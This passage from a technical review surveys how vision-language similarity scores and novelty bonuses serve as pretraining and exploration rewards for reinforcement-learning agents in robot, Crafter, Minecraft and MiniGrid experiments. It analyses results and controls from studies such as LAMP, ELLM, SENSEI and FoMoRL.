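If the similarity score helps because of what the instructions mean, irrelevant text should work worse. Adeniji and colleagues tested six kinds of text on the cup task. The simplest was "Pick up the" followed by an object's name. Four others paired relevant or irrelevant verbs with either synonyms for an object in the scene or random nouns. The last used lines from the opening of *Hamlet*, such as "Tush, tush, 'twill not appear."

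The five kinds of instruction led to fairly similar results. Relevant verbs with synonyms worked best, and the researchers used them in the main experiments. They conclude that LAMP is robust to the choice of wording, but the instructions labeled irrelevant were still fairly relevant. The irrelevant verbs include "Reach for", "Grasp at" and an instruction to lift the object, and the random nouns for "bag" include "gift bag" and "lunch bag".

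The lines from *Hamlet* are a better control. Without the novelty bonus, agents pretrained on them learned the cup task about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions. The meaning of the text apparently made little difference in this condition.

Meaningless text could still help in several ways. R3M rates the change since the first image, so it may reward visible changes regardless of the text. Different lines also give different rewards, which may lead the agent to practise different movements. With almost any reward, the agent also learns how the arm looks and moves. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues scrambled LIV's embeddings, the success rate hardly changed.

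The main experiments support the same conclusion. All the relevant verbs describe grasping or lifting, but the test tasks included pushing a button. An agent cannot have learned to push buttons by following instructions to pick things up, so any benefit on that task must come from something more general, such as reaching toward objects or predicting the arm's movement better.

With the novelty bonus, however, agents pretrained on *Hamlet* did much worse than agents pretrained on relevant instructions. Adeniji and colleagues suggest that the novelty bonus already makes the agent explore widely, so the quality of the score matters more for directing that exploration to useful places. This is the study's best evidence that the text's meaning matters, and it comes from the combination of score and novelty bonus that LAMP uses.

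However, this explanation does not fit all the results. Pretraining on the *Hamlet* score plus the novelty bonus was much less effective than pretraining on the *Hamlet* score alone. If the text were merely useless, the combination should have worked about as well as novelty alone, which was a good pretraining reward in other tests. The meaningless score might have interfered with the search for novelty, but it is unclear why it would do more harm with the novelty bonus than alone. With one task and three seeds, chance could also explain part of the difference.

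### Other models and weights

Replacing R3M with CLIP made little difference. Adeniji and colleagues tested this using the same version of the CLIP score as in their plots of expert runs. In the original paper, CLIP worked reasonably well on the cup task, though R3M was more consistent. When they tested more tasks, CLIP and R3M performed about equally well.

R3M's score had followed the expert's progress more accurately than CLIP's, but it gave no clear advantage in pretraining. The researchers would expect this, since they argue that errors should matter less at this stage. But the same result would occur if the content of the score hardly mattered.

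The researchers also varied the weight of the novelty bonus. Pretraining on novelty alone and on the similarity score alone gave similar results, and combining them worked best, especially on the saucepan task. Larger novelty weights were generally better. In the revised paper, the similarity score alone was competitive on every task tested. It did much worse as a task reward in Fu and colleagues' trials, where the raw score solved none of ten tasks, but the two tests differ because LAMP's agents went on to learn from a hand-written reward.

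### Goals from a language model

In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained agents on sparse rewards. Their method, ELLM, compares text with text instead of images with text. In the game Crafter, a program uses the game's internal data to describe what the agent can see and what it is carrying. A language model uses this description to suggest goals, such as "chop tree". After each action, another program describes what the agent did. If the embeddings of that description and a suggested goal are similar enough, the agent receives their cosine similarity as a reward.

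Each goal counts only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, agents repeated a few easy goals and explored much less.

The researchers changed Crafter to make sensible goals more valuable. The original game has 17 actions, including a "do" action that attacks a zombie or drinks water depending on what is in front of the player. They replaced these with 260 combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them pointless. They also made enemies easier to defeat and reduced the materials needed to build a crafting table, though undoing these last two changes made little difference.

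During pretraining, ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents with novelty bonuses unlocked fewer than three, while an agent with perfect goals and rewards unlocked about nine. ELLM did well even though many of its goals were bad:

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and possible | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Pointless, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
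| Unsuited to the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

About a third of the rewarded goals were therefore pointless, which supports the idea that pretraining can tolerate errors. Missing goals may be worse than pointless ones. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so agents had no reason to learn a skill they needed for mining stone.

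The language model also had help from its prompt, where the examples included six of the ten sensible goals for which agents received rewards. When the prompt gave only two example goals, the share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but agents explored about as well.

ELLM's other big advantage is its accurate descriptions. The researchers tested a weaker version with a captioning model trained on 847 human captions and 900 synthetic ones. It missed 11% of achievements on average and often rewarded the wrong one, especially when two descriptions shared a word. For example, an agent that chopped a tree usually also earned the reward for chopping grass. Performance dropped but remained fairly good. However, the program only captioned actions that had succeeded in the game, so an agent could not earn a reward for a failed attempt, as it could with an image-text score.

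Du and colleagues acknowledge that in some environments, training a captioner may take more work than collecting demonstrations or writing a reward by hand. When Huang and colleagues later re-tested ELLM in the original game, an ELLM agent did no better than one given a novelty bonus, which also suggests that the special conditions mattered.

### Unlearning before the first success

After pretraining, the researchers gave the Crafter agents seven new tasks, including attacking a cow, making a wooden sword and planting two saplings in a row. Six of the tasks had sparse rewards. Every pretraining method failed at mining stone with a fully sparse reward, so the researchers added rewards for the intermediate steps.

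Continuing to train the pretrained agents worked poorly for every pretraining method, even the one with perfect goals. Early in fine-tuning, agents often stopped moving around and interacting with objects. Du and colleagues think this happens because rewards suddenly become much rarer. An agent that has been earning several rewards per episode estimates that its usual actions will bring similar returns. When those actions earn nothing, the agent lowers its estimate of their value, takes them less often, and loses the skills that might have led to its first success.

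Lower learning rates, frozen network layers and rescaled rewards only partly solved the problem, and they made learning slower or the final policy worse than training from scratch. LAMP's agents did not face the same conditions, because their shaped reward gave feedback from the start. With only a sparse reward, they might have unlearned their behaviour in the same way.

Using the pretrained policy to guide a new agent's exploration worked better. The researchers trained the new agent from scratch and let the pretrained policy choose half of the exploratory actions that the agent would otherwise have taken at random. The pretrained policy stayed fixed, so it could not unlearn anything. Its role resembles that of FuRL's helper, except that the agent it guides learns only from the task reward.

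ELLM was the only pretraining method that led to some successes on all seven tasks. Results varied greatly between tasks and between seeds, depending on which skills an agent happened to learn. The version that did best on average also received a list of each task's subgoals, which is more information than a sparse reward and a single instruction provide.

Continued training can work if the pretraining reward is close enough to the task reward. In Housekeep, a simulated robot must put misplaced household objects where people normally keep them. ELLM rewarded the agent for following a language model's judgments about whether each object belonged in each place. The agents then trained on the correct placements. ELLM had higher success rates than the other methods during pretraining in three of four rooms, and it matched or beat them after fine-tuning. Performance dipped only slightly when the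 reward changed, except in the version that received its goals as text.

### Video similarity in Minecraft

*LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) returned to comparing video with text. A language model suggests tasks from a list of nearby objects, and MineCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on Minecraft videos, scores the agent's attempts. *LiFT* smooths this score and rewards the agent only when the smoothed score reaches a new maximum, as in the earlier Minecraft study.

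The agents trained in 40 starting situations without any task reward and were then tested on eight tasks, such as milking a cow, shearing a sheep and fighting a zombie. LiFT succeeded in 50% of trials, compared with 19% for the policy it started from. The language model's instructions worked about as well as instructions written by people, which gave 49%. Two agents that sought novelty instead succeeded in 14% and 16%.

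LiFT depended on its starting policy, which came from VPT, a model that had learned to play by imitating people. In shorter training runs, LiFT succeeded 42% of the time with VPT and 0% with a randomly initialised policy. Nam and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the difficulty of learning Minecraft from scratch, but they also suspect that the similarity score is too sparse or imprecise, because it was often high for behaviour related to the task without peaking at the decisive moment. LiFT therefore shows that video-text similarity can improve a competent policy, but not that it can train one from scratch. The researchers did not follow this training with a task reward, so its benefit for later learning is unknown.

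### Guiding the search for skills

A similarity score can also scale another pretraining reward instead of adding to it. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) builds on METRA, a method that teaches an agent a varied set of skills without a task. Its method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a factor derived from CLIP's similarity score for the current image and a written intention. The factor is α for undesirable behaviour, so such behaviour receives no reward when α = 0, and FoG is identical to METRA when α = 1. High similarity also earns nothing when METRA's reward is zero. *COLLIE* (2026) also guides skill discovery, but with a small number of human labels.

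### A sparse reward with a pretrained world model

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success with a sparse reward. GPT-4 compares pairs of images from the environment and chooses the more interesting one, and a small network learns to score images to match these choices. During pretraining, the agent earns this score as a reward instead of image-text similarity. As in LAMP, it also earns a novelty bonus from Plan2Explore.

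In a dungeon task where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, the weights of the two rewards depend on the interest score. Normally, the interest score has a weight of 1 and the novelty bonus a weight of 0.1. When the interest score is in its top 10%, its weight falls to 0.3 and the weight of the novelty bonus rises to 1. The agent therefore goes to an interesting place and then tries new actions there.

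This novelty bonus was important in another task, where the agent had to open a chest with a key. With the interest score alone, the agent often brought the key to the chest but then hovered beside it, because opening the chest ended the episode and stopped the reward. Pretraining without a task reward can thus cause the same problem as in the example of the gripper at the window. A novelty bonus helps because repeating the same behaviour gradually earns less.

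After 500,000 steps of exploration, the agent trained on a reward of 1 for completing the task and a penalty of 0.01 for actions that did not change the screen. Sancaktar and colleagues kept the agent's world model, which predicts the results of actions, but trained a new policy for the task. Across ten seeds, agents with this model learned both tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. A world model from Plan2Explore alone did not consistently help, so the interest score seems to have contributed.

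Keeping the world model avoids the unlearning that Du and colleagues observed, because predictions about keys and doors remain useful when the reward changes. But the agents may also have started with some knowledge of the task reward, since their world model includes a predictor of it and they sometimes completed the tasks during exploration. If the predictor learned from those successes, the new policy did not have to discover the reward from scratch.

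The researchers report that their agent needed roughly a hundredth as many steps as PPO on the key-and-door task, where PPO took more than 20 million. That count leaves out 500,000 steps of exploration and another 500,000 that supplied the images for GPT-4. Including them reduces the advantage to around twentyfold, and part of that comes simply from using a world model.

No published study seems to have pretrained an agent on an image-text similarity score and then given it only a sparse task reward. A direct test could repeat LAMP with a reward only for success, and compare agents that keep training the pretrained policy with agents that keep only the pretrained world model. Adding the *Hamlet* lines as a control on every task would also show whether the instructions need to mean anything.

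## Novelty bonuses computed in image-text embeddings

A novelty bonus computed from a vision-language model's embeddings needs no description of the task. In grid mazes and simulated houses, agents with this bonus often learned faster than agents whose novelty bonus used other features. The benefit seems to come mostly from how the embeddings group similar situations, so the bonus does not require CLIP to detect whether the agent has completed the task. But in early trials with large robot policies, novelty bonuses have not raised success rates.

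### Rewarding a change of scene

Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, present a simple version, FoMoRL. After each step, the program computes

r_change = ‖clip(new image) − clip(previous image)‖ / √N

The numerator is the distance between CLIP's embeddings of the two images. N is the number of visits the agent has made to the new state in the current episode, including this one. The agent receives the reward r_task + ρ · r_change. CLIP stays fixed during training, and the method does not use its text network.

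Suppose an agent opens a door and the embedding moves by 2.0 (the distances are invented). With ρ = 0.005, one of the values Gupta and colleagues used, the agent earns a bonus of 0.005 × 2.0 / √1 = 0.01. The fourth time it reaches the same state, it earns 0.005 × 2.0 / √4 = 0.005. A step down an empty corridor that moves the embedding by 0.4 earns 0.002 on the first visit.

Dividing by √N reduces the bonus the agent can earn by alternating between two very different states, but it doesn't ensure that the agent won't exploit the bonus this way, as Gupta and colleagues say it does. Opening and closing the door for 200 steps would earn 2.0 without the division, twice the reward for success, and about 0.37 with it.

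The counts reset every episode, so this bonus does not fade during training and can still dominate the task reward. With γ = 0.99, delaying success by one step reduces the discounted task reward by 0.01, while reaching a new cell adds 0.4ρ. When ρ is above 0.025, the agent therefore earns more by visiting new cells than by finishing the maze, as long as new cells remain. This fits Gupta and colleagues' observation that, on some tasks, a larger weight distracted agents so much that they failed to learn.

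### Nine tasks in grid mazes

Gupta and colleagues compared FoMoRL with RIDE, which uses the same formula but learns its own embeddings during training by modelling the effects of actions. Both methods received raw images of the area in front of the agent. The table gives the average return after training, which is not a success rate because MiniGrid gives smaller rewards for slower solutions.

| Task | RIDE | FoMoRL |
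|---|---|---|
| Door and key | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 7 rooms of size 4 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| The same, with a ball that changes colour | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 7 rooms of size 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 10 rooms of size 4 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 10 rooms of size 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 rooms of size 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze | 0 | 0.96 |
| Key corridor | 0 | 0.90 |

In the obstructed maze, the agent must find keys hidden in boxes and move balls that block the doors. FoMoRL's average return over all nine tasks was 86% higher than RIDE's, but more than 90% of that difference came from the three tasks that only FoMoRL learned.

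Neither method learned to solve the two largest mazes. In the training logs, FoMoRL agents collected their bonus by moving from cell to cell, and opened doors only when one happened to be in view. Most of the episode was over before they could reach the goal. Gupta and colleagues then computed the bonus from a picture of the whole maze, while the policy still received only the partial view. With this change, FoMoRL reached returns of 0.63 and 0.64 in the two mazes.

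CLIP's usefulness in MiniGrid is surprising because the game looks so unlike photographs. To test what CLIP recognises, the researchers gave it one MiniGrid image and several descriptions. CLIP assigned 79% to a description with the correct colours and 20% to one with a wrong colour. It also distinguished the yellow square containing a circle from the one containing a dash, by 87% to 13%.

CLIP did not recognise these squares as an unlocked and a locked door. That would be a serious problem for a similarity bonus with the instruction "open the door", and similarity bonuses did lower scores in Huang and colleagues' MiniGrid trials. A novelty bonus, however, only needs the two squares to have different embeddings.

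### Separating the embeddings from the count

FoMoRL's success could come from CLIP, from the visit count, or from RIDE's difficulty with raw images. Andres and Del Ser (2024) tested these possibilities with PPO agents on six MiniGrid tasks in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*. They gave RIDE a compact code that lists the type, colour and state of the object in each cell, while FoMoRL still used images. The table shows how many steps, in millions, the agents needed to learn the best policy, with three runs per setting.

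| Task | RIDE, partial view | FoMoRL, partial view | RIDE, full view | FoMoRL, full view | RIDE, full view, no count | FoMoRL, full view, no count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 rooms of size 4 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 3.19 | 14.92 |
| 7 rooms of size 8 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 2.80 | Failed | 11.89 |
| 12 rooms of size 10 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 4.06 | Failed | 25.32 |
| Key corridor | 6.82 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 5.13 | 5.27 | 7.12 |
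| Larger key corridor | Failed | 17.06 | 7.92 | 8.15 | 11.95 | Failed |
| Obstructed maze | 39.03 | 19.92 | 29.02 | 16.53 | 24.76 | 15.54 |

Using the compact code, RIDE learned the key corridor and the obstructed maze even with a partial view, although it had scored 0 on both in the earlier study. The earlier comparison therefore probably exaggerated the advantage of CLIP's embeddings, though the two studies also used different learning algorithms. With a full view, RIDE beat FoMoRL clearly in the smaller key corridor and narrowly in the larger one. Andres and Del Ser suggest that these tasks contain more kinds of objects, which help RIDE learn to distinguish states, while CLIP's fixed embeddings cannot adapt.

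The full view helped both methods on every task they could learn. A simulator can easily provide this view, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has no picture of the whole floor.

Removing the visit count usually slowed learning. Without it, FoMoRL needed 26 times as many steps in the seven small rooms and six times as many in the twelve-room maze. In the obstructed maze, both methods were slightly faster without the count, but the difference could be due to chance.

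RIDE failed in two mazes both with and without the count, so these failures don't support Andres and Del Ser's conclusion that RIDE depends more on the count than FoMoRL does. On the four tasks that both methods learned with a full view and the count, removing the count multiplied RIDE's training time by at most 3.4. FoMoRL's training time rose far more on one of these tasks, and FoMoRL failed on another.

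The trial also did not test a bonus based on the count alone, 1/√N. Andres and Del Ser cite earlier work in which novelty within the episode was sometimes more useful on its own, so it is unclear how much CLIP's embeddings add. They also tuned the bonus weight for each task, and the best value for FoMoRL ranged from 0.0005 to 0.01.

### Simulated houses and streets

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, worked with three-dimensional scenes, which are closer to the photographs that CLIP learned from. They took two standard novelty methods and replaced the features that each one uses:

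- Never Give Up (NGU) stores the features of states visited during the episode. The bonus is larger when the current state is far from its nearest neighbours in this memory.
- Random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus in several earlier trials, trains one network to copy the output of another that has fixed random weights. The copy is poor for unfamiliar images, so its error serves as the bonus. The error shrinks as images become familiar. Tam and colleagues replaced the random network with a pretrained one.

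In one test, agents in a simulated city received only the NGU bonus and no task reward. The researchers divided the map into 1,024 squares and counted how many an agent reached in an episode.

| Features used for novelty | Squares reached |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 60 |
| Features learned during training | 83 |
| Features from an ImageNet classifier | 111 |
| CLIP image embeddings | 153 |
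| CLIP text embeddings of exact captions | 225 |
| The agent's true coordinates | 346 |

The captions came from a program with access to the simulator's data. They described the object in front of the agent, such as a post office or a fire hydrant, but not the agent's location. Even so, agents that sought new captions covered almost three times as much of the city as agents with the standard NGU features.

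In a simulated house, agents received a reward of 1 for lifting the right object, putting an object on a bed or tray, or finding a toy hidden in one of several rooms. The policy received the task instruction, but the bonus did not use it. Image-text embeddings improved NGU's sample efficiency by 50–70% on the lifting and placing tasks and by 18–38% on the search task. RND agents also learned the search task 41% faster with a pretrained target network. Image embeddings worked about as well as exact captions in the house, so the method does not need perfect descriptions.

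The researchers ran two further tests to find out why the pretrained features helped. In one, they checked whether it was because these features stay fixed, while the standard NGU features change during training. They took the standard features from a trained agent and kept them fixed, but new agents using them learned no faster.

The other test used features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with object labels. These features helped with lifting and placing but made the search worse. Tam and colleagues attribute the difference to language, because captions describe whole scenes while ImageNet labels name single objects. But CLIP was also trained on far more images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

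Features trained without language can also improve a novelty bonus. Davoodabadi, Hashemi Dijujin and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *PreND*, put a network pretrained on Atari images into RND and got higher scores than with ordinary RND. They tested only two games, with two seeds each, so the evidence is weak.

### Do the words need to mean anything?

Captions may help simply because they reduce many images to far fewer descriptions. A television showing static constantly produces new images, but a person would describe them all as "a TV with no signal". An agent that seeks new descriptions soon has no reason to keep watching. Tam and colleagues found that RND agents learned the lifting task 33% faster when novelty depended on captions instead of images.

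The bonus's usefulness also depends on which images share a description. In another experiment, Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption the agent's images and used its error as the bonus. They compared this with a shuffled version that assigned captions to arbitrary groups of images with similar visual features, keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents with the correct captions did better than those with shuffled captions, which still learned to lift objects faster than agents with ordinary RND but failed at placing and searching.

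The shuffled groups separated images that belong together, such as two views of the same bed. They may also have been harder to predict, since two nearly identical images could fall on opposite sides of an arbitrary boundary. If so, the agent would keep earning a bonus in familiar places.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used text messages from the environment, such as "go to the red door", instead of image-text embeddings. Its novelty method, L-NovelD, gives one bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and another for receiving unfamiliar messages. Across 13 tasks in MiniGrid and the dungeon game MiniHack, the average return of the middle half of runs rose from 0.41 without the message bonus to 0.76 with it. The researchers then replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" might become 1 and "go to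 the blue door" 2. This removed the meaning of the words but kept states with the same message grouped together. L-NovelD's performance did not change significantly.

Meaning mattered more in their other method, L-AMIGo, where one network sets goals for another. The original method uses positions in the maze as goals, and L-AMIGo uses messages. The average return was 0.57 with positions, about 0.64 with numbered messages and 0.84 with the real messages. About three-quarters of the gain in L-AMIGo therefore came from the words themselves, although Mu and colleagues conclude that language mainly helps by grouping states. The words' larger role makes sense, because an agent carrying out a goal can use what it knows about yellow doors to reach a red one, while an agent rewarded for novelty only has to notice that something new has happened.

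The best-supported explanation for why language helps a novelty bonus is that it groups situations usefully, and the labels themselves hardly matter. This explanation does not apply directly to CLIP, because CLIP has no fixed groups and the distances between its embeddings could carry some of the meaning that is lost when arbitrary numbers replace labels. A direct test would cluster CLIP's image embeddings, number the clusters and give a bonus for reaching a new number.

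Even with good groups, the bonus has to decrease. When Mu and colleagues gave a fixed reward for every message, agents did worse than with no bonus because they kept repeating easy actions, such as walking into the nearest wall. Rewarding the discounted change from step to step, as Goyal and colleagues had done, made no difference. Message novelty without the bonus for unfamiliar states worked less well than L-NovelD, probably because messages can be too rare to guide an agent by themselves.

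### Combining novelty with interest

LAMP and SENSEI both pair a novelty bonus with a score meant to steer the agent toward useful behaviour. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, Sancaktar and colleagues found that agents handled most objects more often with SENSEI than with novelty alone. Of the novelty-only methods, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm out, while RND mostly moved it around the centre of the image and hit buttons. SENSEI worked about as well when the vision-language model wrote its own description of the desk, so nobody had to name a task or describe the scene.

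Other recent methods combine the two ideas differently:

- Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use a vision-language model to mark the objects relevant to a written task. The agent learns to reproduce these marks, and its accuracy determines the bonus. A real robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task. Unlike FoMoRL, this method needs a task description.
- In *Curriculum-Based Multi-Tier Semantic Exploration via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GPT-4o rates how promising a scene looks for exploration. The program rounds the rating to one of three levels and combines it with rewards based on the layout of the space and the objects in it.
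- *What You Think is What You See* (2026) describes agents that are themselves vision-language models. Before each action, the agent predicts what will happen next. The bonus is larger when the next image differs more from the prediction.

### Novelty in large robot policies

Robots increasingly start from large pretrained policies that take camera images and an instruction as input and can already perform many tasks. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) applies RND to the robot's state and the output of such a policy's vision-language model. The resulting novelty bonus supplements a reward of 1 for success.

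These features detect unfamiliar tasks. Yardımcı trained the RND network on episodes of tasks that the policy could already solve. The network then gave an episode of an unsolved task a higher novelty score than one of a solved task 82–84% of the time (chance is 50%). For another robot policy, the figure was 95–97%. The network did no better than chance on a pool of 90 tasks when it used features from the part of the policy that produces movements.

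Yardımcı also shows how easily a novelty bonus can outweigh the task reward. The program gives a bonus only for novelty above a running average, weighted so that the bonuses in an episode should add up to a tenth of the reward for success. In a test on stored episodes, the total stayed close to this target when the running average started from real data, but was 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for success when the average started from zero.

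The first training runs, one with the bonus and one without, showed no gain from the bonus on tasks the policy had never solved. One run of each kind is too few to rule out a benefit. But Yardımcı also cites *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026), in which agents with a novelty bonus succeeded in 55.5% of attempts, compared with 58.4% for agents that explored through random variation in their actions. On the hardest tasks, the rates were 10.5% and 13.3%.

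The results may have been better in mazes because an agent that enters a new room is often closer to the exit, so looking for novelty also brings progress. A robot at a table can reach many new states by dropping things or knocking them over, but very few of those states bring it closer to finishing the task.
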